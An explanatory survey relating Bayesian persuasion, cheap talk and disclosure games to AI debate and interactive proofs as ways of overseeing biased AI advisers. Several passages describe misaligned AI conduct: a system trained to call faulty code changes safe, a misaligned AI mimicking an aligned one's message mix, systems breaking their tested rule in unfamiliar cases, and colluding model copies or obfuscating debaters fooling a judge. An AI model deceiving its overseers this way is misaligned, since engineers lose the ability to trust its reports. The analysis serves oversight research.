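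*Truthful AI Advisors* takes the opposite position, that cheap talk is the better starting point, because language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that an outsider has verified. Wolitzky also considers the commitment assumption of Bayesian persuasion often inappropriate. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with real cases in which the audience can usually find out what the speaker's rule is. For example, medical journals require researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling patients. By contrast, an engineer who downloads a model's weights has the complete rule but cannot tell from reading them how often the model calls faulty code safe.

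The persuasion model's 60% rule is the best one only if the trainers score each candidate rule after the judge has learned it. Suppose instead that the judge in training approves every change the system calls safe, and never adjusts. The system then gets more reward by calling the other 40 faulty changes safe as well, so training pushes it towards 100 approvals out of 100. Training can therefore settle on a rule that an informed judge would ignore. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the receiver's parameters stay fixed while reinforcement learning improves the sender.

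An uninformed judge might follow the speaker's advice. In both economic models, however, the judge has correct beliefs about the sender's rule. In persuasion the judge observes the rule. In cheap talk, as *Information Bargaining* points out, knowledge of the rule enters only through the equilibrium analysis. A judge with correct beliefs is never worse off for listening, since it can ignore the message. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) extends this guarantee to one kind of judge that does not update its beliefs correctly. The guarantee does not cover an engineer who is wrong about the rule. If the system calls every change safe, an engineer who believes it is right in 30 cases out of 100, while an engineer who takes no advice and rejects every change is right in 70.

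An engineer can learn the rule from experience if the truth about past changes eventually comes out. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) bound how much the sender loses when the receiver has to infer the rule from repeated interactions instead of knowing it already. The bound grows with the number of signals and shrinks as the receiver's best responses become easier to tell apart. When they optimised a safety-alert system for such a receiver, it used fewer signals. But learning takes many cases. An engineer who follows up 100 "safe" reports and finds that half were wrong knows the true share only to within about 10 percentage points either way.

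A company may find it easier to record how often the system says "safe" than to check whether each report was right. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study what a judge can learn from a sender who can break its announced rule as long as the overall share of each message stays the same. The answer depends on whether the sender gains by swapping which cases get which message. In one example, a car dealer announces a rule under which 60% of cars pass, including all the good ones. An unsold good car is worth more to the dealer than an unsold bad one, so the dealer secretly fails the good cars and passes bad ones in their place. Buyers foresee this, so the dealer cannot convey any useful information. In the other example, a school prefers placing a strong student to placing a weak one, so it has no reason to swap them and can follow its best rule.

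If the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts, it gains nothing by swapping messages, so every rule is credible in this sense. This is true of an AI system that gains equally from each approval. A cap on its share of "safe" reports could therefore sustain an informative rule, although the system would gain just as much from giving out the same number of those reports at random. A hidden aim would make it prefer some ways of assigning the reports to others, and the company's records would not show that aim. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a misaligned AI that sends the same mix of messages as an aligned one.

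Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report follows the announced rule with some probability, and otherwise the sender picks the message. The judge cannot tell which has happened. Suppose an AI system follows its tested rule in 80% of cases and says "safe" regardless in the other 20%, perhaps because those cases look unlike anything in its tests. That 20% contains 14 of the 70 faulty changes. If the tested rule is strict enough to pass only 16 of the other 56, the system again reports 30 faulty changes as safe, and the engineer still approves 60 changes. But if the system follows its rule in fewer than 4/7 of cases, it reports more than 30 faulty changes as safe in the remaining cases alone. Even a perfect rule in the other cases could not reduce that number, and an engineer who knew this would stop approving anything.

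Cheap talk seems the better model when an engineer has no record of a system's earlier reports. The persuasion model becomes more realistic when somebody has published how often the deployed version's reports were wrong on similar work, and when the system behaves in use as it did in those tests.

### How much can a user gain from a committed AI adviser?

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, assume full commitment and a user who knows the rule. The facts are a string of n bits. The user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI system scores a point for each bit the user guesses to be 1. For example, each bit could represent a module of a program, with 1 for sound and 0 for faulty, and the system would score a point for each module the engineer approves.

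Let R₀ be the number of the n bits that the user expects to get right without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI system, the user can expect to get at most (n + R₀)/2 right, so the advice removes at most half of the user's expected errors. For example, an engineer who expects to judge 6 out of 10 modules correctly alone can expect at most 8 with the system's help. Since the user can expect to get at least half of the bits right by guessing, advice can raise the expected number of correct bits by at most a factor of 3/2.

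The proof uses a simple rule that the system can always follow. The system takes the real string, draws a second one at random from the same distribution, and shows the user both without saying which is real. Any bit that is 1 in either string is then at least as likely to be 1 as 0 in the real string, so the user is willing to guess 1. The system's best rule must give it at least as high a score as this one does. Guesses of 1 on bits that are really 0 are errors, so the system's minimum score limits how high the user's score can be.

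If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The system then faces the prosecutor's problem separately for each bit, and for a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, its best rule is exactly the prosecutor's. Correlation between bits can help the user, because slanting the message about one bit then affects what the user infers about others. In an example with six bits, the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible factor therefore lies between about 1.26 and 1.5.

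The main theorem limits how much the user can gain but does not promise any gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. It also assumes that when several rules are equally good for the system, the system uses the one that is best for the user. Adding up correct guesses suits some tasks better than others, because one missed fault can ruin a whole release, however many modules the engineer judged correctly. Yachbes and Tardos leave to future work other ways of scoring the user, AI systems that know only some of the facts, and cases with several senders, where a second system might gain by revealing what the first one obscures.

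## Does adding an opposing speaker bring out the truth?

A sceptical judge can work out what a silent sender is hiding, but many of the people Jin and colleagues tested were not sceptical enough. An opponent could make up for that by showing the missing evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this works in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. If the judge is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, one sender may be enough and competition may add nothing. For a naive judge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

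Even a naive judge decides correctly if, for every wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove the case for it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates this result in terms of facts. If some sender wants the judge to know the truth, whatever it is, full revelation is the only equilibrium.

Suppose the engineer's decision depends on three test results, for speed, memory and security. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, which makes eight combinations, and release is right if at least two results are good. An AI builder wants release and an AI critic wants delay. Both have all three results and cannot fake them. The engineer is naive, so she follows the majority of the results she sees and draws no conclusion from any that are withheld.

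Without a critic, the builder shows only good results, so the engineer approves whenever there is at least one good result. She is wrong in the three combinations with exactly one. When a critic shows the bad results, the engineer sees every result and is always right. Small changes to the rules undo some or all of this gain.

| Who speaks, and how | Combinations judged correctly, out of 8 |
|---|---|
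| Builder alone | 5 |
| Builder and critic, both free to show everything | 8 |
| Each may show only one result | 5 on average |
| The critic cannot prove the security result | 7 on average |
| The critic also gains from release | 5 |

When each speaker can show only one result, all six mixed combinations look like a tie, and the engineer can only toss a coin. In the fourth row, the engineer sees a false tie when security and one other result are bad, because the builder hides the security result and the critic cannot show it. An engineer who knew the builder had this result would infer that it was bad. Milgrom and Roberts likewise conclude that some settings need both competition and a sceptical judge. A critic who could garble the builder's evidence would cause a different problem, because even genuine proof might fail to persuade the engineer.

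The last row matters for AI systems that review each other's work. Sumner's reviewers, for example, were copies of the model that wrote the code. Telling a reviewer to assume that the code is wrong creates opposed interests only to the extent that the reviewer acts on that instruction.

Rival sellers may also lack the opposed interests needed to bring out the truth. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) studies buyers who infer too little from a seller's silence. It finds that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated buyers necessarily protects these naive buyers. Sellers can exploit them when products differ in quality, high quality is likely from the start, and many other buyers are sophisticated. Campaigns to educate buyers may then encourage exploitation.

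### Can two senders make cheap talk exact?

Without hard evidence, an opponent can contradict a false report but cannot prove it false. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a judge who consults two informed experts in turn. In this setup, no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, adding a chance for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

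Suppose θ is 0.30 and both experts want an action 0.05 above θ. If the first reports 0.35, the second has no reason to object. If the second instead wants an action 0.05 below θ, it has a reason to object, although the judge still has only one expert's word against the other's. The result therefore depends on opposed biases, which give the second expert a motive to object.

Two experts who share a bias can still mislead the judge when they report simultaneously. If the judge acts on the lower of the two numbers, neither expert can raise the action by exaggerating alone, but if both report 0.35, both get exactly what they want. Two copies of one AI model could exaggerate in the same way without agreeing to do so.

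*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) looks for ways of consulting agents that withstand such collusion. In its model, communicating to influence the decision wastes resources. The only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal is to consult agents with opposed interests in public, one after another. Efficient means that everyone gets the payoff they would have had if all the facts were known. The arrangement needs neither a mediator nor commitment, and it looks much like AI debate.

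When the judge has to decide several things at once, hearing from two senders can let the judge learn the exact truth even from free talk. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Marco Battaglini, who showed that a fully revealing equilibrium then almost always exists. For example, suppose the engineer sets the hours for security tests and speed tests. Sender A wants 4 hours less of each, while Sender B wants 4 hours less of security testing and 4 hours more of speed testing.

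Sender A is biased only about the total hours of testing, and sender B only about how many more hours one kind of test needs than the other. The engineer can therefore ask A for the difference and B for the total. With quadratic payoffs, neither sender gains by lying if the other is honest.

This method requires knowing each sender's bias precisely. It also fails if the biases lie along the same line, even in opposite directions. For example, if B wanted 4 hours more of each kind of test, both senders would be biased about the total and neither about the difference. Direct opposition therefore makes this method fail, although it helps a lot with hard evidence.

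### Does competition always produce more evidence?

In persuasion models, senders choose what to investigate before anyone knows the results, and rivalry can leave the judge with less information. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer, independently of the other drug. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either tell every consumer whether its drug will work well for them or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from A and from B.

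| | B reveals nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

If only B reveals, 80% of consumers learn that B's drug will not work well for them, and those among them who always buy a drug choose A's. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal. If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

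Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that this general condition is necessary and sufficient for collusion never to reveal more than competition, whatever the senders want. In the main step of the proof, they suppose that collusion reveals more than some equilibrium. At least one sender would then prefer the collusive outcome and could produce it alone, so that sender would deviate, which contradicts equilibrium.

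Collusion is a weak standard of comparison when both senders prefer silence, because colluding senders would then reveal nothing. If each of two senders can reveal everything, full revelation is still an equilibrium, since neither can take back what the other has shown. Silence can also be an equilibrium.

AI debate will often fail to meet Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition that each sender can reveal on its own anything the senders could reveal together. A debater with a word limit cannot add everything the two debaters could have shown together, and a reviewer who sees only the changed lines of code cannot test what the AI that wrote them knows about the rest. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the senders choose simultaneously and that none can drown out the others with useless messages. If senders speak in turn, one may keep quiet because speaking would lead others to reveal more.

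### Who will look for the evidence?

Evidence usually takes effort to find, and the judge may be unable to observe that effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 paper by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole about a judge who can reward investigators only according to the final decision. In that setting, two advocates with opposed interests either find more information than one unbiased investigator or cost less to employ.

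Suppose, for example, that there may be evidence for a project and evidence against it. Each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The judge expands the project if the only evidence found is for it, cancels it if the only evidence found is against it, and leaves it as it is if there is evidence on both sides or neither.

Suppose the judge pays a single investigator a bonus whenever the decision changes. After one search, the chance of a change is 1/2. After two searches, reported honestly, the decision changes only if exactly one succeeded, and the chance of that is also 1/2. The second search therefore costs 1 without raising the expected bonus. An investigator who could hide evidence would have a reason to do both searches if the bonus were above 4, but would hide one result if both searches succeeded.

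Now one advocate earns a bonus if the project expands, and the other earns one if it is cancelled. An advocate who does not search never earns the bonus. If both search, each earns it with probability 1/4, so a bonus just above 4 covers the cost of searching. The judge gets the results of both searches, and neither advocate finds anything it would want to hide.

Debate training also rewards each side only through the judge's verdict, so this is probably the closest economic argument for giving an AI critic an adversarial role. The second sender adds a separate incentive to search for evidence. But the argument assumes that the overseer can't observe effort, so it would no longer be persuasive if the overseer could tell one system to do both searches and confirm that it had.

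Hyun Song Shin's 1998 comparison of two opposing advocates with one neutral investigator, which Gentzkow and Kamenica also summarise, depends on the advocates having independent information. Each advocate observes a separate signal about the facts and can prove what they saw, while the investigator observes only one signal. Together, the advocates always give the judge more information than the investigator's single signal would.

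Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. When two independent signals agree, they are wrong only about 6% of the time. When they disagree, which happens in 32% of cases, the judge knows the question is still open. The second signal doesn't reduce the overall error rate of a judge who is forced to answer, which stays at 20%, but it helps a judge who can order more tests by showing when to order them. If the two speakers are copies of one model that read the same file, their signals may not be independent. And if one speaker is an expert and the other a quack with no signal, the judge first has to work out which is which.

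### What if the judge can hear only a few arguments?

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a judge who can hear only two arguments. Five equally important facts each support one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three facts in their favor should win. Debaters can show facts that help them but cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that picks the wrong winner in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

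If only one debater speaks and any two supporting facts are enough to win, the judge is wrong in all 10 combinations where that debater has exactly two. A better rule divides the facts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires two from the same group. A debater with three supporting facts always has such a pair, while a debater with exactly two wins in only 4 combinations, so the judge makes 4 errors.

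With two debaters who each show one fact at the same time, even the best rule makes 5 errors, one more than with a single speaker. If the second debater hears the first before answering, the minimum falls to 3. One rule that achieves this, with the facts as test results and the AI builder speaking first, is:

| The builder shows that this result is good | The critic wins only by showing that this one is bad |
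|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the builder shows result 1 and the critic answers with 3, the builder wins, although each side has shown one fact of equal weight. The critic would have answered with 2 if it could, so answering with 3 implies that result 2 is also good. In Glazer and Rubinstein's equilibrium, the judge then gives the builder a 75% chance of being right, compared with 20% if the critic had answered with 2.

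The builder also wins if the two facts are swapped, so that the builder shows 3 and the critic answers with 1. So the judge cannot use a fixed ranking of the facts, and must judge a counterargument by what it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this property.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people follow a similar logic, and put questions to students at Tel Aviv University. One group of 38 students had to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by choosing one other capital with equally good evidence of improvement. Half chose Manila, while no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the evidence of decline was about Amsterdam instead, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. To counter a report about Tuesday's television programmes, 69% of 58 students preferred a report about Wednesday to one about Thursday.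 Glazer and Rubinstein say these intuitions need more experimental work.

A natural preference for close answers may be too crude to help the judge much, though. In the example of the five capitals, suppose the second speaker must answer an East Asian city with another East Asian city, and any other city with one from outside the region. The judge then makes 7 errors, compared with only 4 when a single speaker has to show two cities from the same group. Adding an opponent can therefore leave the judge worse off than placing a good burden of proof on one speaker.

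Allowing claims as well as evidence removes all the errors. The builder names three results that it says are good, and the critic wins only by proving that one of them is bad. A builder with at least three good results cannot lose, while a builder with fewer must include a bad one. The judge checks at most one result. This works largely because the builder has to stand by all three claims, and a single refutation settles the matter. Irving and colleagues want AI debate to work the same way, so that a debater can win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments.

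### How did hard evidence work in the first AI debate experiment?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters could see the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, 4 or 6 in total, which they could choose but not fake. The judge, a neural network, saw only the revealed pixels.

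Irving and colleagues trained this judge on randomly chosen pixels and did not retrain it for debate. It was naive in the economic sense, because it treated pixels that a debater selected as if they were chosen at random. The table shows its accuracy.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate in which the liar can change its claim | Debate with claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
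| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with fixed claims overstates the effect of choosing pixels well, because fixing the claims also cuts the judge's options from ten digits to two. The comparison is fairer when the liar can change its claim, since the judge still considers all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The gains there are about 12 and 15 percentage points. Like the builder's list of three results, fixing the claims helps because a liar can no longer adapt its story to the evidence.

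Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, the honest debater preferred the right decision but could not prove the case for it.

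The debaters were not trained either. A search program chose each pixel by simulating thousands of continuations against the judge. The result is therefore some evidence about the game under strong play, but little evidence about what a model would learn by playing it. Debates over text came later.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a game that combined claims with evidence. Two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued in ordinary language before a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel. If one player made a false claim about a pixel, the other could reveal that pixel and win, so not challenging a claim meant accepting it. They report that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, but they played only informally and published no accuracy figures.

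### Can rival AI companies cancel out each other's biases?

Collina and colleagues consider AI companies that care about what the user does, not about winning a debate, and whose products are all misaligned in different ways. They assume that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, plus a constant, is close to the user's own payoff. More precisely, there are nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that ΣwᵢUᵢ + c is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world, where Uᵢ is company i's payoff and ε measures the remaining misalignment.

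The main example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each sponsor values the patient's health but gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes the other. The average of the two payoffs then equals the patient's health.

Suppose slanted advice reduced patients' average benefit by 0.1. The sponsors' payoffs add up to twice the patient's benefit, so switching to the best possible advice would raise their sum by 0.2, and at least one sponsor would gain. That sponsor could make the switch alone, because frank advice from either one would lead the doctor to the same prescriptions. The slanted advice was therefore not an equilibrium. The general theorem, proved by the same argument, guarantees the user a payoff within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.

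The argument holds only if every company is able to give the best advice and the user knows each company's rule and responds to it as well as possible. The right companies must also be in the market, because if one of the two sponsors left, the doctor would again face a single biased adviser. Collina and colleagues relax some of these requirements in other versions. In one, the user tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee holds without further assumptions about how the facts are distributed.

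Their experiments mostly test whether the condition on preferences is plausible. In one, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, while 100 rewordings of the prompt supplied the imperfect AI systems. Two others used average human film ratings and individual answers to opinion polls. Each time, the best weighted average matched the human substantially better than any single system did. Only the size of this improvement is informative, because an average fitted to the data can put all its weight on the best single system and so can never do worse.

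Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for a simplified game in which the user picks one system. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better. They calculated these results from specified payoffs and did not train language models to compete for users.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the framework to many users. Its weaker condition requires a suitable combination of company payoffs for each user. This can describe companies that care how many users take a certain action. Its stronger condition instead requires a group of companies whose payoffs are each roughly a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, with every user's payoff counting in at least one of those sums.

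Both conditions can fail if the companies share a bias. Collina and colleagues suggest that training errors may average out across many models, but this requires the errors to be centred on what the user wants. If every company gains when users spend more time with its product, every weighted average of their payoffs includes that gain, and adding another company with the same interest would not remove it.

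## How do interactive proofs differ from economic persuasion games?

In the economic models, what a judge learns depends on what the senders want, and a bias they all share can mislead the judge. Computer scientists also study untrustworthy speakers, but most of their results assume nothing about the speaker's aims. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. They exchange messages, the verifier may toss coins that the prover cannot see, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the statement.

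Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, precisely define the two standards that prover-verifier training takes from interactive proofs. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true statement accepted. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement with at most a small probability δ, however much computing power the prover has.

Suppose a prover claims that two colas taste different, and the verifier cannot tell them apart. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose which cola to pour, then asks the prover which it is. If the colas taste different, the prover is right every time. If they don't, the prover is right half the time, so the probability of answering correctly in all ten of ten rounds is 1/1,024. The verifier needs no opinion about why the prover is making the claim or how likely it was to be true.

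### How does a debate check a sum of 1,024 numbers?

A debate adds a second prover who argues the other side. Suppose a log records how long each of 1,024 tests took. The AI builder claims that the total is 50,007 seconds, but the correct total is 50,000. The engineer can look up any entry but doesn't have time to add them all up.

1. The builder states one total for the first 512 tests and another for the last 512. The engineer checks that they add up to 50,007.
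2. The AI critic names the half whose total is wrong.
3. The builder splits that half into two groups of 256 and states a total for each. The engineer checks the addition again, and the critic again names the wrong group.
4. After ten rounds only one test is left, and the engineer looks up its time in the log.

The builder can move the 7-second error or spread it out, but two correct totals cannot add up to a false one. At least one group's total is therefore wrong in every round, and a critic who always names a group with a wrong total ends at a single false number. An honest builder cannot lose, because all its totals are correct and the last number will match the log whichever groups the critic names. The engineer does ten additions and one lookup instead of 1,023 additions and 1,024 lookups, and doubling the list would add only one round.

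This saving depends on the critic knowing where the error is. If the builder hid the whole error in one entry and the critic named groups at random, the debate would reach that entry once in 1,024 attempts on average. The engineer would do just as well by checking one random entry without a debate.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. With n = 100, nobody could test all the candidates, but the debate takes only about 100 rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test a single number at the end.

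### What can a judge with limited time decide?

Complexity theorists usually limit a judge to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The questions that such a judge can answer alone form the class P.

With one message from a prover, the judge can also decide questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that the judge can check. One example is whether any input can crash a particular program within a minute. A prover who knows such an input sends it, and the judge runs the program on it. If no such input exists, no message will convince the judge that one does. But the prover has no obvious short way to show that nothing crashes the program, since there may be far too many inputs to try.

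A second speaker helps with harder questions, such as "Is there a setting of the program's options under which no input crashes it?" The builder names a setting, the critic looks for an input that causes a crash, and the engineer runs the program once. Irving and colleagues write this as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x the setting, y the input and H the judge's final check. The builder can win only if some x passes the check for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

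Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially, optimal play decides every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The halving method shows why debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can run for about 2ⁿ steps before it has to repeat itself. In each round, the builder states the contents of the memory at the midpoint and the critic picks the half that contains a mistake. After about n rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins under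 optimal play by going through the possible exchanges one at a time and reusing the same memory.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can do as much if the judge may ask it random questions. However, his method translates the whole computation into algebra, so it needs a complete description of every step. No such description exists when some steps call an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Human judgement is an oracle in this sense, since nobody can write out the rule a lawyer uses to decide that a clause is misleading. Debate still works with an oracle because the judge needs to consult it only about the one step in dispute.

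### What does doubly-efficient debate prove?

The 2018 result allows both debaters unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need it. To state the midpoint of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, for example, the debater has to know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, roughly what it takes to solve the problem once, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The debates are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge, who does much less.

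Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the task consists of steps that people could check if they had enough time. In their example, experts could judge every passage of a long contract, but paying them to read the whole contract for each training example would be too expensive.

In the simplest version, the builder writes out every step, the critic picks one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic finds a wrong step by doing the work itself and comparing. Extra computing power does not help a dishonest builder, because a false conclusion requires at least one wrong step. For a task with T steps, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, while the number of questions for human judges does not grow with T.

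The debaters and the judge can both consult the oracle, but a debater uses what it learned in training to predict how people would answer, while the judge asks real people. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the debaters can work through a very long task while people spend little time on it. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without people and trust the builder's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

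People do not always agree, so another version treats each human answer as random. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The builder leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks raters and compares the share who find a clear flaw with the estimate.

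Many small errors in such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability must change by less than K points. Under this condition, an honest builder wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true, and a false claim wins against an honest critic with probability at most 2/5. If the debaters argue the same claim 101 times independently, the majority verdict is wrong in at most about 2% of cases.

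The number of human answers grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure the raters' split to within a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the proof by computer, and that version has different constants. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the number of human answers grows than of how many an overseer would need.

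Its assumptions are also hard to meet. The debaters must predict human answers very accurately, and the task must have a written solution of reasonable length that people could check. Without such a solution, a liar may be able to build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest debater cannot find with reasonable effort.

The judge's reading time can also be very short. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the builder writes down the result of every logic gate in a circuit, which is a computation made of simple operations such as AND and OR. The critic then gives the address of one faulty gate. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the address and 3 for the gate's result and two inputs, a total of 23 bits from a transcript of more than a million. More generally, for any question that a debate of polynomial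 length can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### Could one prover be enough?

Debate needs two models with equal abilities and suitable incentives, one of which tells the truth, and Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that these conditions will hold in practice. They would prefer a single prover, but a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out for some tasks that use an oracle. Suppose 1,024 people vote, and the judge must decide whether the number of "yes" votes is odd. One misreported vote changes the answer, so without a second debater to point to it, the judge would have to check every vote.

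Chen and colleagues therefore study tasks whose answer stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their methods, the prover first uses cryptography to fix its record of all the answers, so it cannot change them later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from that record, and the judge checks a few entries at random. If the conclusion can be wrong only when more than 1% of the entries are false, a judge who checks 300 random entries will find a false one behind a wrong conclusion at least 95% of the time, whether the record holds ten thousand entries or ten million. This method protects only against provers without enough computing power to break the cryptography.

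Whether an overseer needs a second debater thus depends partly on the task. A few errors may not change a survey result with a wide margin, but a single line in a million lines of code can make the whole program unsafe.

### Where do the two theories differ?

| | Interactive proofs and debate | Economic persuasion games |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Follows a fixed procedure | Updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action |
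| Prior beliefs | None needed, since the result holds for each question separately | Players know how likely each state of the facts is |
| Payoffs | None for a single prover; in debate, one side wins and the other loses | Depend on the judge's action, and often on the facts |
| Computing limits | Central to the theory | Usually none |
| Who commits | The judge | The sender in Bayesian persuasion; nobody in cheap talk or disclosure |
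| Guarantee | Holds against every strategy the liar could use | Holds in equilibrium |

Unlike the guarantee for a single prover, the guarantee for debate requires the other debater to play the honest strategy well. If it does, the guarantee holds whatever the liar does. In the example with 1,024 tests, a critic that never objected would let a false total stand.

The usual economic models cannot describe an engineer who has a log but does not know the sum of its entries. They assume an ideal Bayesian, who would already know the sum because it follows from the entries, so a debate could teach her nothing about it. In an interactive proof, the judge can have all the facts and still not know what follows from them, like an engineer with a million lines of code in front of her.

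Economic models can describe partial success. In the cheap-talk example, a sender with a bias of 1/20 sends one of three vague messages, and the judge's expected loss can be calculated. A proof system does not model a sender who shares some of the judge's interests, and it does not treat silence as informative. It is also of little use when nobody can check the decisive fact, whereas economists can still work out how much a biased sender would reveal.

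A judge who has to act on a verdict also needs prior beliefs. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes to a program are sound, as in the earlier persuasion example, and that true claims win with the limiting probability of 3/5 and false claims with the limiting probability of 2/5. Then 18 sound changes and 28 faulty ones win their debates. Only 39% of the winners are sound, so an engineer who requires at least an even chance that a change is sound should reject them. If she takes the majority verdict of 101 debates about each change, about 95% of the winners are sound. She can get the error rates from the proof theorem, but she also needs the 30% figure and her own payoffs to decide whether those rates are good enough.

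### Why does the judge have to commit?

In economic terms, a proof protocol is a mechanism, and it works only if the judge follows it. Suppose the engineer has seen many honest totals and expects the next one to be honest too. If she decided each time whether to look up the last number, she might skip it as a waste of time. A builder who could count on her skipping it would win with a false total. The engineer therefore has to check the number even when she is almost sure what she will find.

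In a Stackelberg game, one player, called the leader, fixes a strategy first and the others respond to it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in their prover-verifier game, complete and sound play corresponds exactly to equilibria in which the verifier leads. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves a similar result for approximate equilibria, including games with several provers.

The outcome depends heavily on which side moves first. When the AI system chose the tests in the persuasion example, it picked ones that 30 of the 70 faulty changes would pass. If the engineer instead commits to the majority verdict of 101 debates, fewer than two of the 70 would pass on average. This comparison assumes that the protocol can check changes of this kind and that an honest critic takes part.

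The judge can also commit to payments. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) describes a system that Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, in which a prover lies only if lying raises its pay. Suppose the prover reports what share of 1,024 modules is sound. The judge checks one module at random and pays 1 − (r − x)², where r is the reported share and x is 1 for a sound module and 0 for a faulty one. Reporting the true share earns the highest average payment, so the judge needs only one message and one check. But a prover who is off by a single module loses only about a millionth of the maximum payment on average, and even a slight interest in the wrong answer could outweigh that loss.

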